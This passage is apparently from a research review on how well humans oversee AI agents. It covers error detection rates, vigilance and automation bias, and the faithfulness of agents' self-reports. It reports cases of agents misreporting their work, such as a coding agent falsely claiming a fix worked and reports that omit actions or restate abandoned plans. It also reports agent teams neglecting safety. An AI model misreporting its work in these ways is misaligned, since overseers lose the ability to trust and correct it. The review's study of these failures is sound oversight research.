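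The new interface cut the average time participants took to correctly identify a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. But it also raised their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, while their confidence in the correct answers they accepted fell from 5.0 to 4.7. Low confidence therefore no longer gave any indication that an accepted answer might be wrong, as it had to some extent with the old interface. Each figure for wrongly accepted answers comes from only eleven judgements, and the confidence interval for the increase barely excludes zero.

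The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers filled in the requirements by hand from the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a tick beside it. Automating this step might add other mistakes.

Two of the four wrong answers also left something out, and omissions are hard to spot in any record of what the agent did. In one, the agent reported that no Isabelle Adjani film met a set of conditions, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. Screenshots of the pages it visited can't show whether it missed a film, so the reviewer has to search again. One participant said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

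Even so, acceptance by these reviewers was more informative than approval of a permission prompt. With the old interface, they accepted 46% of wrong answers and 92% of right ones, so they were half as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. The equivalent ratio for permission prompts was roughly 0.89. If 10% of an agent's answers were wrong, about 5% of the answers accepted in such a review would be wrong.

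### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can run an agent's code as well as read it, which should make errors easier to find. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who had at least basic Python skills. Each completed six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote a function directly into their file. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automated checks before they could submit it. The researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

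The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a "silent defect": it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have come to zero.

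Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They fixed 28% in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them their results from the first. One participant said that learning of a failure made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". The first-round figure is therefore probably closer to the rate at which people fix defects when they have no special reason to be suspicious.

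The average also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of twelve people fixed the billing defect, but only one of twelve fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes. A different set of six defects could easily have given an average of 20% or 60%.

The researchers traced how far participants got in each task with a silent defect:

| Stage reached | Round 1 | Round 2 |
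|---|---|---|
| Started the task | 36 | 35 |
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Few participants skipped checking, but they most often went wrong in deciding what to check. In 23 tasks, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Rerunning the billing example shows that it still works, but doesn't test refunds if the example contains none.

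In five tasks, participants had evidence of a defect in front of them but didn't recognise it. Four of these were in the first round, so part of the later improvement came from reading results better. The increases in recognising and fixing defects were statistically clear, while the increase in relevant checks could have been due to chance.

### Confidence, time and skill

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed a silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so asking these programmers how sure they were would have revealed almost nothing about whether the defect was still there.

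Asking reviewers how thoroughly they had checked would have worked a little better. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness about 0.9 points higher for the one they fixed. But some people give higher ratings than others, so a rating is useful only to someone who knows how that person usually answers.

Participants who recognised the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Those who found it then had to repair and retest the code, so the difference doesn't show that slower review finds more defects. Participants in the web-agent study had nothing to repair, and the difference was much smaller. With the old interface, they took 271 seconds when they caught a wrong answer and 252 when they missed it, and with the new one the times were almost equal.

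Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is plausible because someone can know how to delegate to an agent without knowing how a timetable should treat adjacent classes.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. This difference is the study's most striking result, but also its least certain. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful but that the effect fades after a single success.

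If that were the whole explanation, the rate should have returned to normal. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before any visible failure in the round, so 9% is far below normal. The eleven tasks came from only six people, and one success in eleven is compatible with a true rate of up to about 40%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, so it may be real, but the 9% is too uncertain to use as an estimate.

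### Do other experiments agree?

One proposal for making agent-written code easier to review is to have people read short statements of what the code should do. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can judge such statements when they are written as assertions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition on a function's result is false. The 86 programmers recognised 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way.

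The flawed assertion for a function that returns the elements two lists share looked plausible but failed when one list contained duplicates. Only 10% of the people who saw it rejected it.

Explanations in plain English didn't help overall, even when they were accurate. Compared with no explanation, vague ones that left out part of what the assertion required raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25, while accuracy was 54% rather than 63%. The fall in accuracy is less certain than the rise in confidence. Kaufman and colleagues also found no evidence that experience or skill in Python improved accuracy, which is a reason to doubt the skill effect among the 36 programmers.

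*EduPanel* (2026) reports similar detection rates for experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four.

| Study | Material | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, old interface | Web agent's answers | 54% | 8% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new interface | Web agent's answers | 54% | 0% |
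| Kaufman and colleagues | AI-written assertions | 49% | 26% |
| *EduPanel* | AI ratings of teaching videos | 44% | 10% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Agent-written code | 39% (fixed) | Not reported |

These studies used different tasks, people and definitions of an error, so their agreement on rates of roughly 40% to 55% is partly luck. But because they agree, one badly designed experiment is unlikely to explain the low rates.

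A second review interface also saved time more clearly than it improved accuracy. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a tool that reopens the web pages an agent relied on, with its searches and filters still in place. The 14 participants finished with the correct answer in 46 of 56 trials with the tool and 42 of 56 without it. Correct trials averaged 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without. The agent's answer was already correct in half of the trials, so the accuracy figures don't show how often people detected mistakes. A model chose the pages automatically, which suggests the time saving doesn't depend on researchers preparing displays by hand.

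All of these items were short. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a real project. They took a research paper based on an AI agent's work and inserted errors that misrepresented the results. Four reviewers had one hour with the paper and the code. Together they reported 21 problems, only one of which matched an inserted error, though some of the other 20 may have been real. Four other reviewers, who could also question an AI auditor with access to the full record, found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each. These groups are too small to give a reliable rate, but one match among four people is a bad sign for unaided review of larger work.

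People are not much better at finding errors in one another's papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors. Short training improved detection only modestly.

### Would real reviewers do better?

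Participants in these experiments probably found fewer mistakes because they were checking work they hadn't asked for and would never use. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. Someone who depends on the result would care more and might know what a correct answer looks like.

Other features of these studies made review easier than it usually is. Participants had set aside time for it, and most knew they were looking for mistakes. In the third web-agent study, half of the answers were wrong, so participants who suspected a mistake were right far more often than they would be with a good agent. Many participants in that study also redid the task themselves in the browser, and several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life. Few reviewers would repeat an agent's whole task unless they already doubted the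 result.

The short length of the tasks matters most when applying these results to long workflows. These participants were mostly checking one answer or one function, so they didn't have to find the important passage among tens of thousands of words. In routine review of long agent runs, people would probably catch fewer than about half of the mistakes.

### How developers check in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits and agreed on a plan beforehand, often splitting the job into small pieces, then reviewed the result. They rarely watched an agent while it worked.

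Some developers reviewed everything. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. A practitioner quoted in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) also checked results line by line, explaining, "I'm accountable for it", and said AI had made the work harder. But the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also described four shortcuts, and the experiments give reasons to worry about most of them.

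The first was to judge the work by the plan. One developer read the plan, looked at the result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." Similar reasoning led web-agent reviewers to accept wrong answers because the process looked sensible.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although every silent defect in the programming experiment passed the automated checks. One developer argued that people could ignore the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests. Reviewers would then have much less to read, but they would have to spot wrong tests, and programmers accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw.

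Many reviewers relied on a quick look at summaries, function names or changed files. This can catch a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it seems much less likely to catch a comparison that uses "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", which was the defect in the timetable task.

Developers tended to trust the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same request to two agents and trusted the result more when the agents agreed, which helps only if they don't make the same mistakes.

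Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because no one can follow everything an agent does. That is a fair explanation of why people use them, but it doesn't show that they work. The interviews contain no count of missed errors, and the developers were experienced users with small tasks and generous budgets.

Recorded behavior is consistent with selective checking. In a laboratory study, *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), 11 of the 16 programmers who let AI write their code examined it by hand afterwards. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent-written pull requests (22%) in public projects, and bots wrote some of those comments. Reviewers may still have read the other 78%, since they can read a change without commenting. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026)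 found that agent-written pull requests still get reviewed less often than human-written ones but that the gap is narrowing, so projects seem to be reviewing more of this work.

Finding a mistake also creates more to review. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent to fix one problem, they had to go through the code again because the agent might have changed something else.

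## Why does scrutiny decline, and what restores it?

People tend to check less carefully when the work is repetitive and mostly turns up nothing, as when they review the same code again after every fix. Studies of radar operators, baggage screeners, doctors and plant operators suggest several causes: long hours of watching, the rarity of errors, trust in the machine and loss of practice. These causes need different remedies, and a falling detection rate isn't enough to identify the cause.

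### Weaker judgement or a higher bar

Signal detection theory distinguishes between losing the ability to tell good work from bad and becoming reluctant to object. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a version in which each item gives the reviewer evidence of some strength that something is wrong, and the reviewer objects when that evidence passes a threshold. Faulty items usually give stronger evidence than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap.

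Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from faulty items and from sound ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between those averages. If both kinds of evidence follow normal distributions with the same spread,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where H is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate and z converts a proportion into standard deviations.

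Suppose a reviewer starts the day catching 80% of errors and wrongly stopping 10% of sound steps, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. By the afternoon, the reviewer catches only 50% of errors. The table shows two ways this could happen and how each would affect the review of 1,000 steps that include ten errors.

| | d′ | c | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.12 | 0.22 | 8 of 10 | 99 of 990 |
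| Afternoon, weaker judgement | 0.44 | 0.22 | 5 of 10 | 327 of 990 |
| Afternoon, higher bar | 2.12 | 1.06 | 5 of 10 | 17 of 990 |

Colleagues would probably be happiest with the third reviewer, because nearly one in four of their objections is right, compared with one in 13 in the morning. More rest, knowledge or evidence might help the reviewer whose judgement has weakened. The reviewer with the higher bar tells errors from sound work as well as before, but needs a reason to act on weaker suspicions.

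Detection fell from about 17% to 5% in long sessions of Anthropic's permission-prompt test. Testers could have become more reluctant to refuse commands, or less able to tell harmful commands from harmless ones (lower sensitivity). Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands early on. If they later refused only 0.5%, they had become more reluctant to refuse, but their sensitivity was the same. If they still refused 3%, their sensitivity had fallen by about three-quarters.

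### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar sets. In his laboratory test, people watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed clearly more of these jumps after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention did nothing.

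Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about what declines. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers demanded more evidence as the watch went on, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that observers' sensitivity fell. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies mostly supported Mackworth's finding. Thomson and colleagues later pointed out a flaw in many of the measurements. When observers who already raise almost no false alarms start to demand more evidence, their detection rate falls but their false alarm rate barely changes, and the formula wrongly counts this as lost sensitivity.

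Thomson and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, the stream also included lures, the names of animals without four legs, which people were more likely to pick by mistake. When the researchers compared the targets with only these lures, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared, but the stricter criterion remained.

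Recent results are still mixed on whether sensitivity declines. In an attention test that Klein and Feltmate ran with a colleague, sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.905 to 0.886 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and observers also became stricter. But a reanalysis of a larger study using the same kind of test attributed the apparent loss of sensitivity to lapses, when people weren't responding to the display at all. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses are artefacts but think it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

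Mackworth's experiment is a better model of someone watching an agent's actions scroll past than of someone reviewing finished code. His targets vanished within moments, whereas a permission prompt stays on screen until the user answers it. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays visible. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) also cites evidence that the usual decline may not occur among professionals reading real mammograms, who have strong reasons to care about the result. So fatigue is probably not the main reason people click through prompts.

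### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in short sessions. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar and colleagues.

In 1,000 images, those rates come to 35 missed targets out of 500 in the first case and three out of ten in the second. A reviewer of a very good agent may catch a smaller share of its errors while letting far fewer through, so a less reliable agent would not necessarily be safer.

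Wolfe and Michael Van Wert later attributed the extra misses to two changes. When people expect to find nothing, they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting a target. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets stays about the same. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

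Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people looked for hazards in road videos or for abnormal blood cells. When these were rare, people became stricter if they learned after each item whether they had been right. Without that feedback, their criterion hardly changed.

Users of agents get a misleading form of this feedback. They approve a command, it runs, and nothing bad seems to happen. If the harm from a wrongly approved command appears only weeks later, the approval looks correct at the time, so users will come to think errors are even rarer than they are.

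Kunar and colleagues tested whether telling people they were performing badly made them more careful. Sixty people without medical training looked through 500 mammograms, 4% of which had a cancer added. After each block, the researchers falsely told one group that it was missing around 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. That group missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but it also raised more false alarms, and its ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without didn't detectably change. In a second experiment, participants who got false feedback about both misses and false alarms raised more false alarms without missing fewer cancers.

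### Do reviewers tire, or learn that checking rarely pays?

One explanation for declining scrutiny is that long monitoring uses up a limited supply of attention. Another is that people start out expecting too many errors and object less as they correctly learn how rare errors are. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported the second explanation.

It may even be the best policy. If a reviewer wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes, the ideal criterion is

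$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

where p is the base rate, the share of items that contain an error. Take the reviewer from the morning, with a d′ of 2.12, and suppose that a miss and a false alarm cost the same. At a base rate of 50%, the ideal reviewer catches 86% of errors. At 1%, the same person should catch only 13%, because acting on weaker suspicions would stop too much good work. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the ideal detection rate at 1% goes back up to 86%.

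A company that holds reviewers accountable for every delay but not for the errors they let through should expect even alert, diligent reviewers to approve nearly everything.

People adjust less than this formula predicts, though. A searcher who missed 7% of targets with a neutral criterion at a 50% base rate would be predicted to miss about 53% at a 1% base rate, but Wolfe's participants missed 30%. They may have cared more about misses than about false alarms, or they may have adjusted only part of the way.

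Mackworth's results don't settle the dispute either. Tiredness would explain why people recovered after a half-hour break, but it doesn't easily explain why a telephone call or feedback helped, since a call isn't a rest and feedback provides only information. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention, not to tiredness or a deliberate change of policy. Klein and Feltmate expect that several explanations are true at once, in proportions that depend on the task.

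The two main explanations imply different remedies. If reviewers tire, they need fewer requests, shorter sessions and breaks. If they have learned that checking is rarely worth the effort, a break won't help much, because they return to the same stream of harmless requests. They need a larger share of requests with real problems, or a stronger incentive to find those problems.

Removing routine requests before they reach a person should help on either account, since it cuts the load and raises the share of errors among those that remain. Sending a random half of the requests to a colleague only cuts the load. Comparing these two interventions would be a good test of which account fits agent review. Anthropic's permission-prompt study couldn't separate the accounts, because testers who had worked longer had also seen more harmless commands.

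### Trusting the machine's answer

Unlike Mackworth's observers, reviewers of AI work also have an answer in front of them. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people monitor an automated engine system in a flight simulation while doing two other tasks by hand. Participants missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed the failures much more often. This effect, known as complacency, is worrying for people who do their own work while several agents run.

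Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and argued that complacency and automation bias both come from where people direct their attention. Experts and beginners were both susceptible, and neither simple practice nor instructions reliably prevented the problem.

A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested whether modern training does any better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

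Doctors given error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors given some flawed recommendations. The 76.1% averages cases with flawed and correct recommendations. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with correct recommendations, it got only about 62% of the others right.

The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse answers than right advice, even among doctors with this training. It can't show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice, because every doctor had access to recommendations. Some of the gap comes from good advice helping the comparison group.

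*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment with 27 radiologists, which has the same limitation but shows the effect of experience. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Real users might become suspicious of a system that failed that often, or they might trust one that failed less often even more.

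Other studies are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of a model's responses contained clinically significant fabrications. The doctors overseeing the model caught most of these and made fewer errors overall with its help. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes, and found that notes written with and without it were nearly indistinguishable. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but doctors may still have occasionally accepted a bad suggestion.

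Trust in the machine thus seems to be a serious but uneven problem. The cardiologists had a full case to assess and were explicitly responsible for overseeing the model. People who approve an agent's actions while thinking about something else are more like the participants in the 1993 flight simulation.

### Losing the skill to check

Relying on a machine for months or years might also make people less able to judge its work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), based on an analysis of industrial control rooms rather than an experiment. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves operators to deal with the failures, but operators kept up their skills and knew the current state of the plant by doing that routine work.

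In a 1995 navigation experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people who had relied on an automated adviser took longer to make decisions when it failed, and they understood less about their situation. The loss was smaller when they had kept more control over the decisions. A programmer who takes over a half-finished task from an agent is in a similar position, even if they can program as well as ever.

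The best-known recent evidence for lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen, but used it only on certain days. On days without it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the centres had AI.

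The comparison wasn't randomised, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Doctors may instead have looked less carefully because they were busier. The analysis includes 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced and 1,382 from the three months after, counting those done with AI.

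A Norwegian trial then found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI system. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate fell for three of them and rose for the other three.

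Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The two studies also used different measures. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, so they may have been missing mainly minor growths, some of which the Norwegian measure would exclude. The results also don't necessarily conflict, because the Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, and the Polish figures with a fall of as little as 11% in the odds of finding an adenoma.

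A temporary effect would still matter for agent review, because few developers plan to stop using agents. But both studies concern a visual skill over months or a few years, so they provide little evidence about whether programmers who mostly review code will get worse at reviewing it.

### Deciding first, slowing down and taking breaks

One remedy for automation bias is to make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs meant to stop people from quickly accepting the AI's answer, including one that asked for their decision first. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that tunes its product for user satisfaction would probably remove them.

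Deciding before seeing a model's answer doesn't fully protect reviewers from being misled by it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians answered before and after seeing a model's response. When that response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. Seeing the model's reasoning before a third attempt didn't help. The estimates are extremely imprecise, but their direction suggests caution about relying on explanations.

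It's also unclear how to use the method on a long agent task, because a reviewer can't do two days of work first just to have something to compare with the agent's result. They could write down in advance the requirements a correct result must meet and the cases likely to go wrong, but none of these studies tested that.

The evidence is weaker for prompts that force people to deliberate. A question such as "What would change your mind?" might direct their attention to a doubtful assumption, or they might learn to type anything to get past it. Making people wait isn't a reliable substitute. Kunar and colleagues list slowed responses among the methods that did little to reduce misses of rare targets, although Caruso and colleagues cite evidence that forced delays can reduce the shift in criterion.

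Breaks have the oldest evidence. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. Rotating reviewers between tasks should help for similar reasons, but only if the tasks are different enough. Someone who moves from one agent's harmless prompts to another's gets neither a rest nor a reason to expect more errors.

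Planting known errors for reviewers to find, and giving them feedback, addresses their expectations more directly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that adding trials with planted targets and feedback to a search for rare letters reduced misses, mostly for the type of target planted most often. Eye tracking showed that people had learned to look for that target's features rather than inspecting more items or changing their criterion. A reviewer who often meets planted deletions might therefore get better at spotting deletions but not at noticing a misdirected message.

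### Second readers and named responsibility

Adding a second reviewer is one of the few remedies that have repeatedly reduced the misses that occur when errors are rare. Kunar and colleagues cite two studies in which having two people search the same images reduced misses. If two reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, they catch 75% between them. They gain less when they tend to miss the same errors. If 30 of every 100 errors are too subtle for either reviewer, and each independently catches 50 of the other 70, together they catch about 64. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of correct items, together they may flag as much as 19%.

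Adding a second reader may reduce scrutiny if each reader assumes that the other is checking carefully. The usual remedy is to name a responsible person, but the evidence on making people feel responsible is mixed. Kunar and colleagues found that having participants sign a pledge to do their best reduced misses in a search for letters but not in a search for cancers, perhaps because people already took the cancers seriously. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers. Kunar and colleagues also cite an experiment in which paying people for correct answers and penalising misses helped with rare targets, as the incentive account predicts.

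The most detailed recent test of named responsibility used AI agents, not people. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a manager agent and eight coding agents to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose between these goals because the data made it impossible to meet both.

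Teams of agents chose less safely than single agents running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower on average. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and five points or less for the remaining two.

Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, and when they noticed harm outside their own part, they were less likely to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Across all the models, single agents had a 24-point advantage over teams, which shrank to four points when the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

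Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close it either, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, but not consistently. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable. This combination also worked best in a second task, recommending news articles, although diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there.

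All of the agents were Claude models, and the experiment measured how they traded safety against cost, not whether they spotted mistakes. Unlike human reviewers, agents also don't risk their jobs or reputations. For human reviewers, the result is at most a hypothesis that one person with the authority to stop or change the work may do more than a rule that makes everyone responsible. The result bears directly on workflows in which agents check other agents, since adding more reviewers to the team wasn't enough.

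### Proposals still waiting for tests

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) bring many of these ideas together under the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They report no new experiment. They want developers to build pauses, advance judgements and pointed questions into agents, and employers to provide breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI.

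Mitchell and colleagues' most original concern is a feedback loop. Developers may use approvals as evidence that an agent did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals would teach agents to produce more of it, making the next review harder. This is plausible, but they raise it as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

They reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns something to read while an agent asks permission to act, and because agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a fair reply to complacency, but it doesn't establish that skills are eroding. The Norwegian doctors are a reason to doubt the strongest form of that claim.

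Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that employers monitor the reviewers, for example by tracking whether they spend less time on each item while approving just as many, or no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people will learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave the window open for another minute. Shorter review times also don't necessarily mean less scrutiny, because someone who has learned how an agent usually behaves may need less time to check its work properly.

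They also propose separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the work is approved, and don't discuss its drawback. Separation would have helped at Cigna, where quick denials saved the company money. But the person who benefits from a coding agent's work is often the user who asked for it. An independent reviewer has less reason to approve a doubtful action, but is also less likely to recognise that nobody asked for it.

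## Can the agent's own report stand in for the record of its work?

A reviewer who can't read the whole trace usually starts from the agent's self-report, its closing message about what it did and achieved. The self-report is enough if it is a faithful summary, meaning the trace supports its claims and it leaves out nothing that would change the reviewer's decision.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent's report of a fix was false. A developer's program kept crashing because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent did not find the cause until it was challenged. Its new code discarded every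 database command because each one began with a comment.

The agent had edited the code, but it claimed more than its evidence showed. Small changes to the story illustrate three other failures. If the agent had written that it restarted the server and saw the tables, without doing so, it would have claimed work it hadn't done. If it had run a test, seen it fail and not reported it, that would have been an omission. If it had planned to test the server, skipped that step and then written its report from the plan, it would have reported what it intended to do instead of what it did. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false claims, because the report contains no statement to check against the trace.

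### Four claims about 59 actions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission by matching each claim in a report to at most one action in the log of tool calls:

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{actions that at least one claim refers to}}{\text{all actions}}$$

Across 5,115 sessions, the agents' reports referred to an average of 9.4% of what the agents did. The median was about 5%.

This is mostly because the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so a typical report could refer to at most 4/59, or 6.8%, of the actions. The matching rule also undercounts, because an agent that truthfully writes "I updated all 30 configuration files" gets credit for only one action.

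The second measure, recoverability, has the same weakness. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent must have taken, such as reading, writing or running a command. They scored the list against the log by doubling the number of matching entries and dividing by the combined length of the list and the log. The average score was 0.20, which they interpret as a reader recovering about a fifth of the agent's activity, and the median was 0.14. But a list of four entries, all correct, would score 8/63, or 0.13, against a log of 59 actions. The researchers rejected a similar formula for another part of the study because short reports could never score well on it.

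These figures show that reports are much shorter than logs and include very little of the process, but they are weaker evidence of whether the missing parts mattered. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

### Reports that follow the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start, but they don't always follow it. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could recover a plan, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps. Changing the plan can be sensible when an agent learns something new, and developers were no more likely to change the code later when the agent had departed from its plan. The change becomes a problem for reviewers if the agent's report still describes the original plan.

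To find out, the researchers turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types. They took the longest run of types that the report shared, in order, with each of the others, and divided it by the length of the report. The "repair index" is the plan's score minus the log's:

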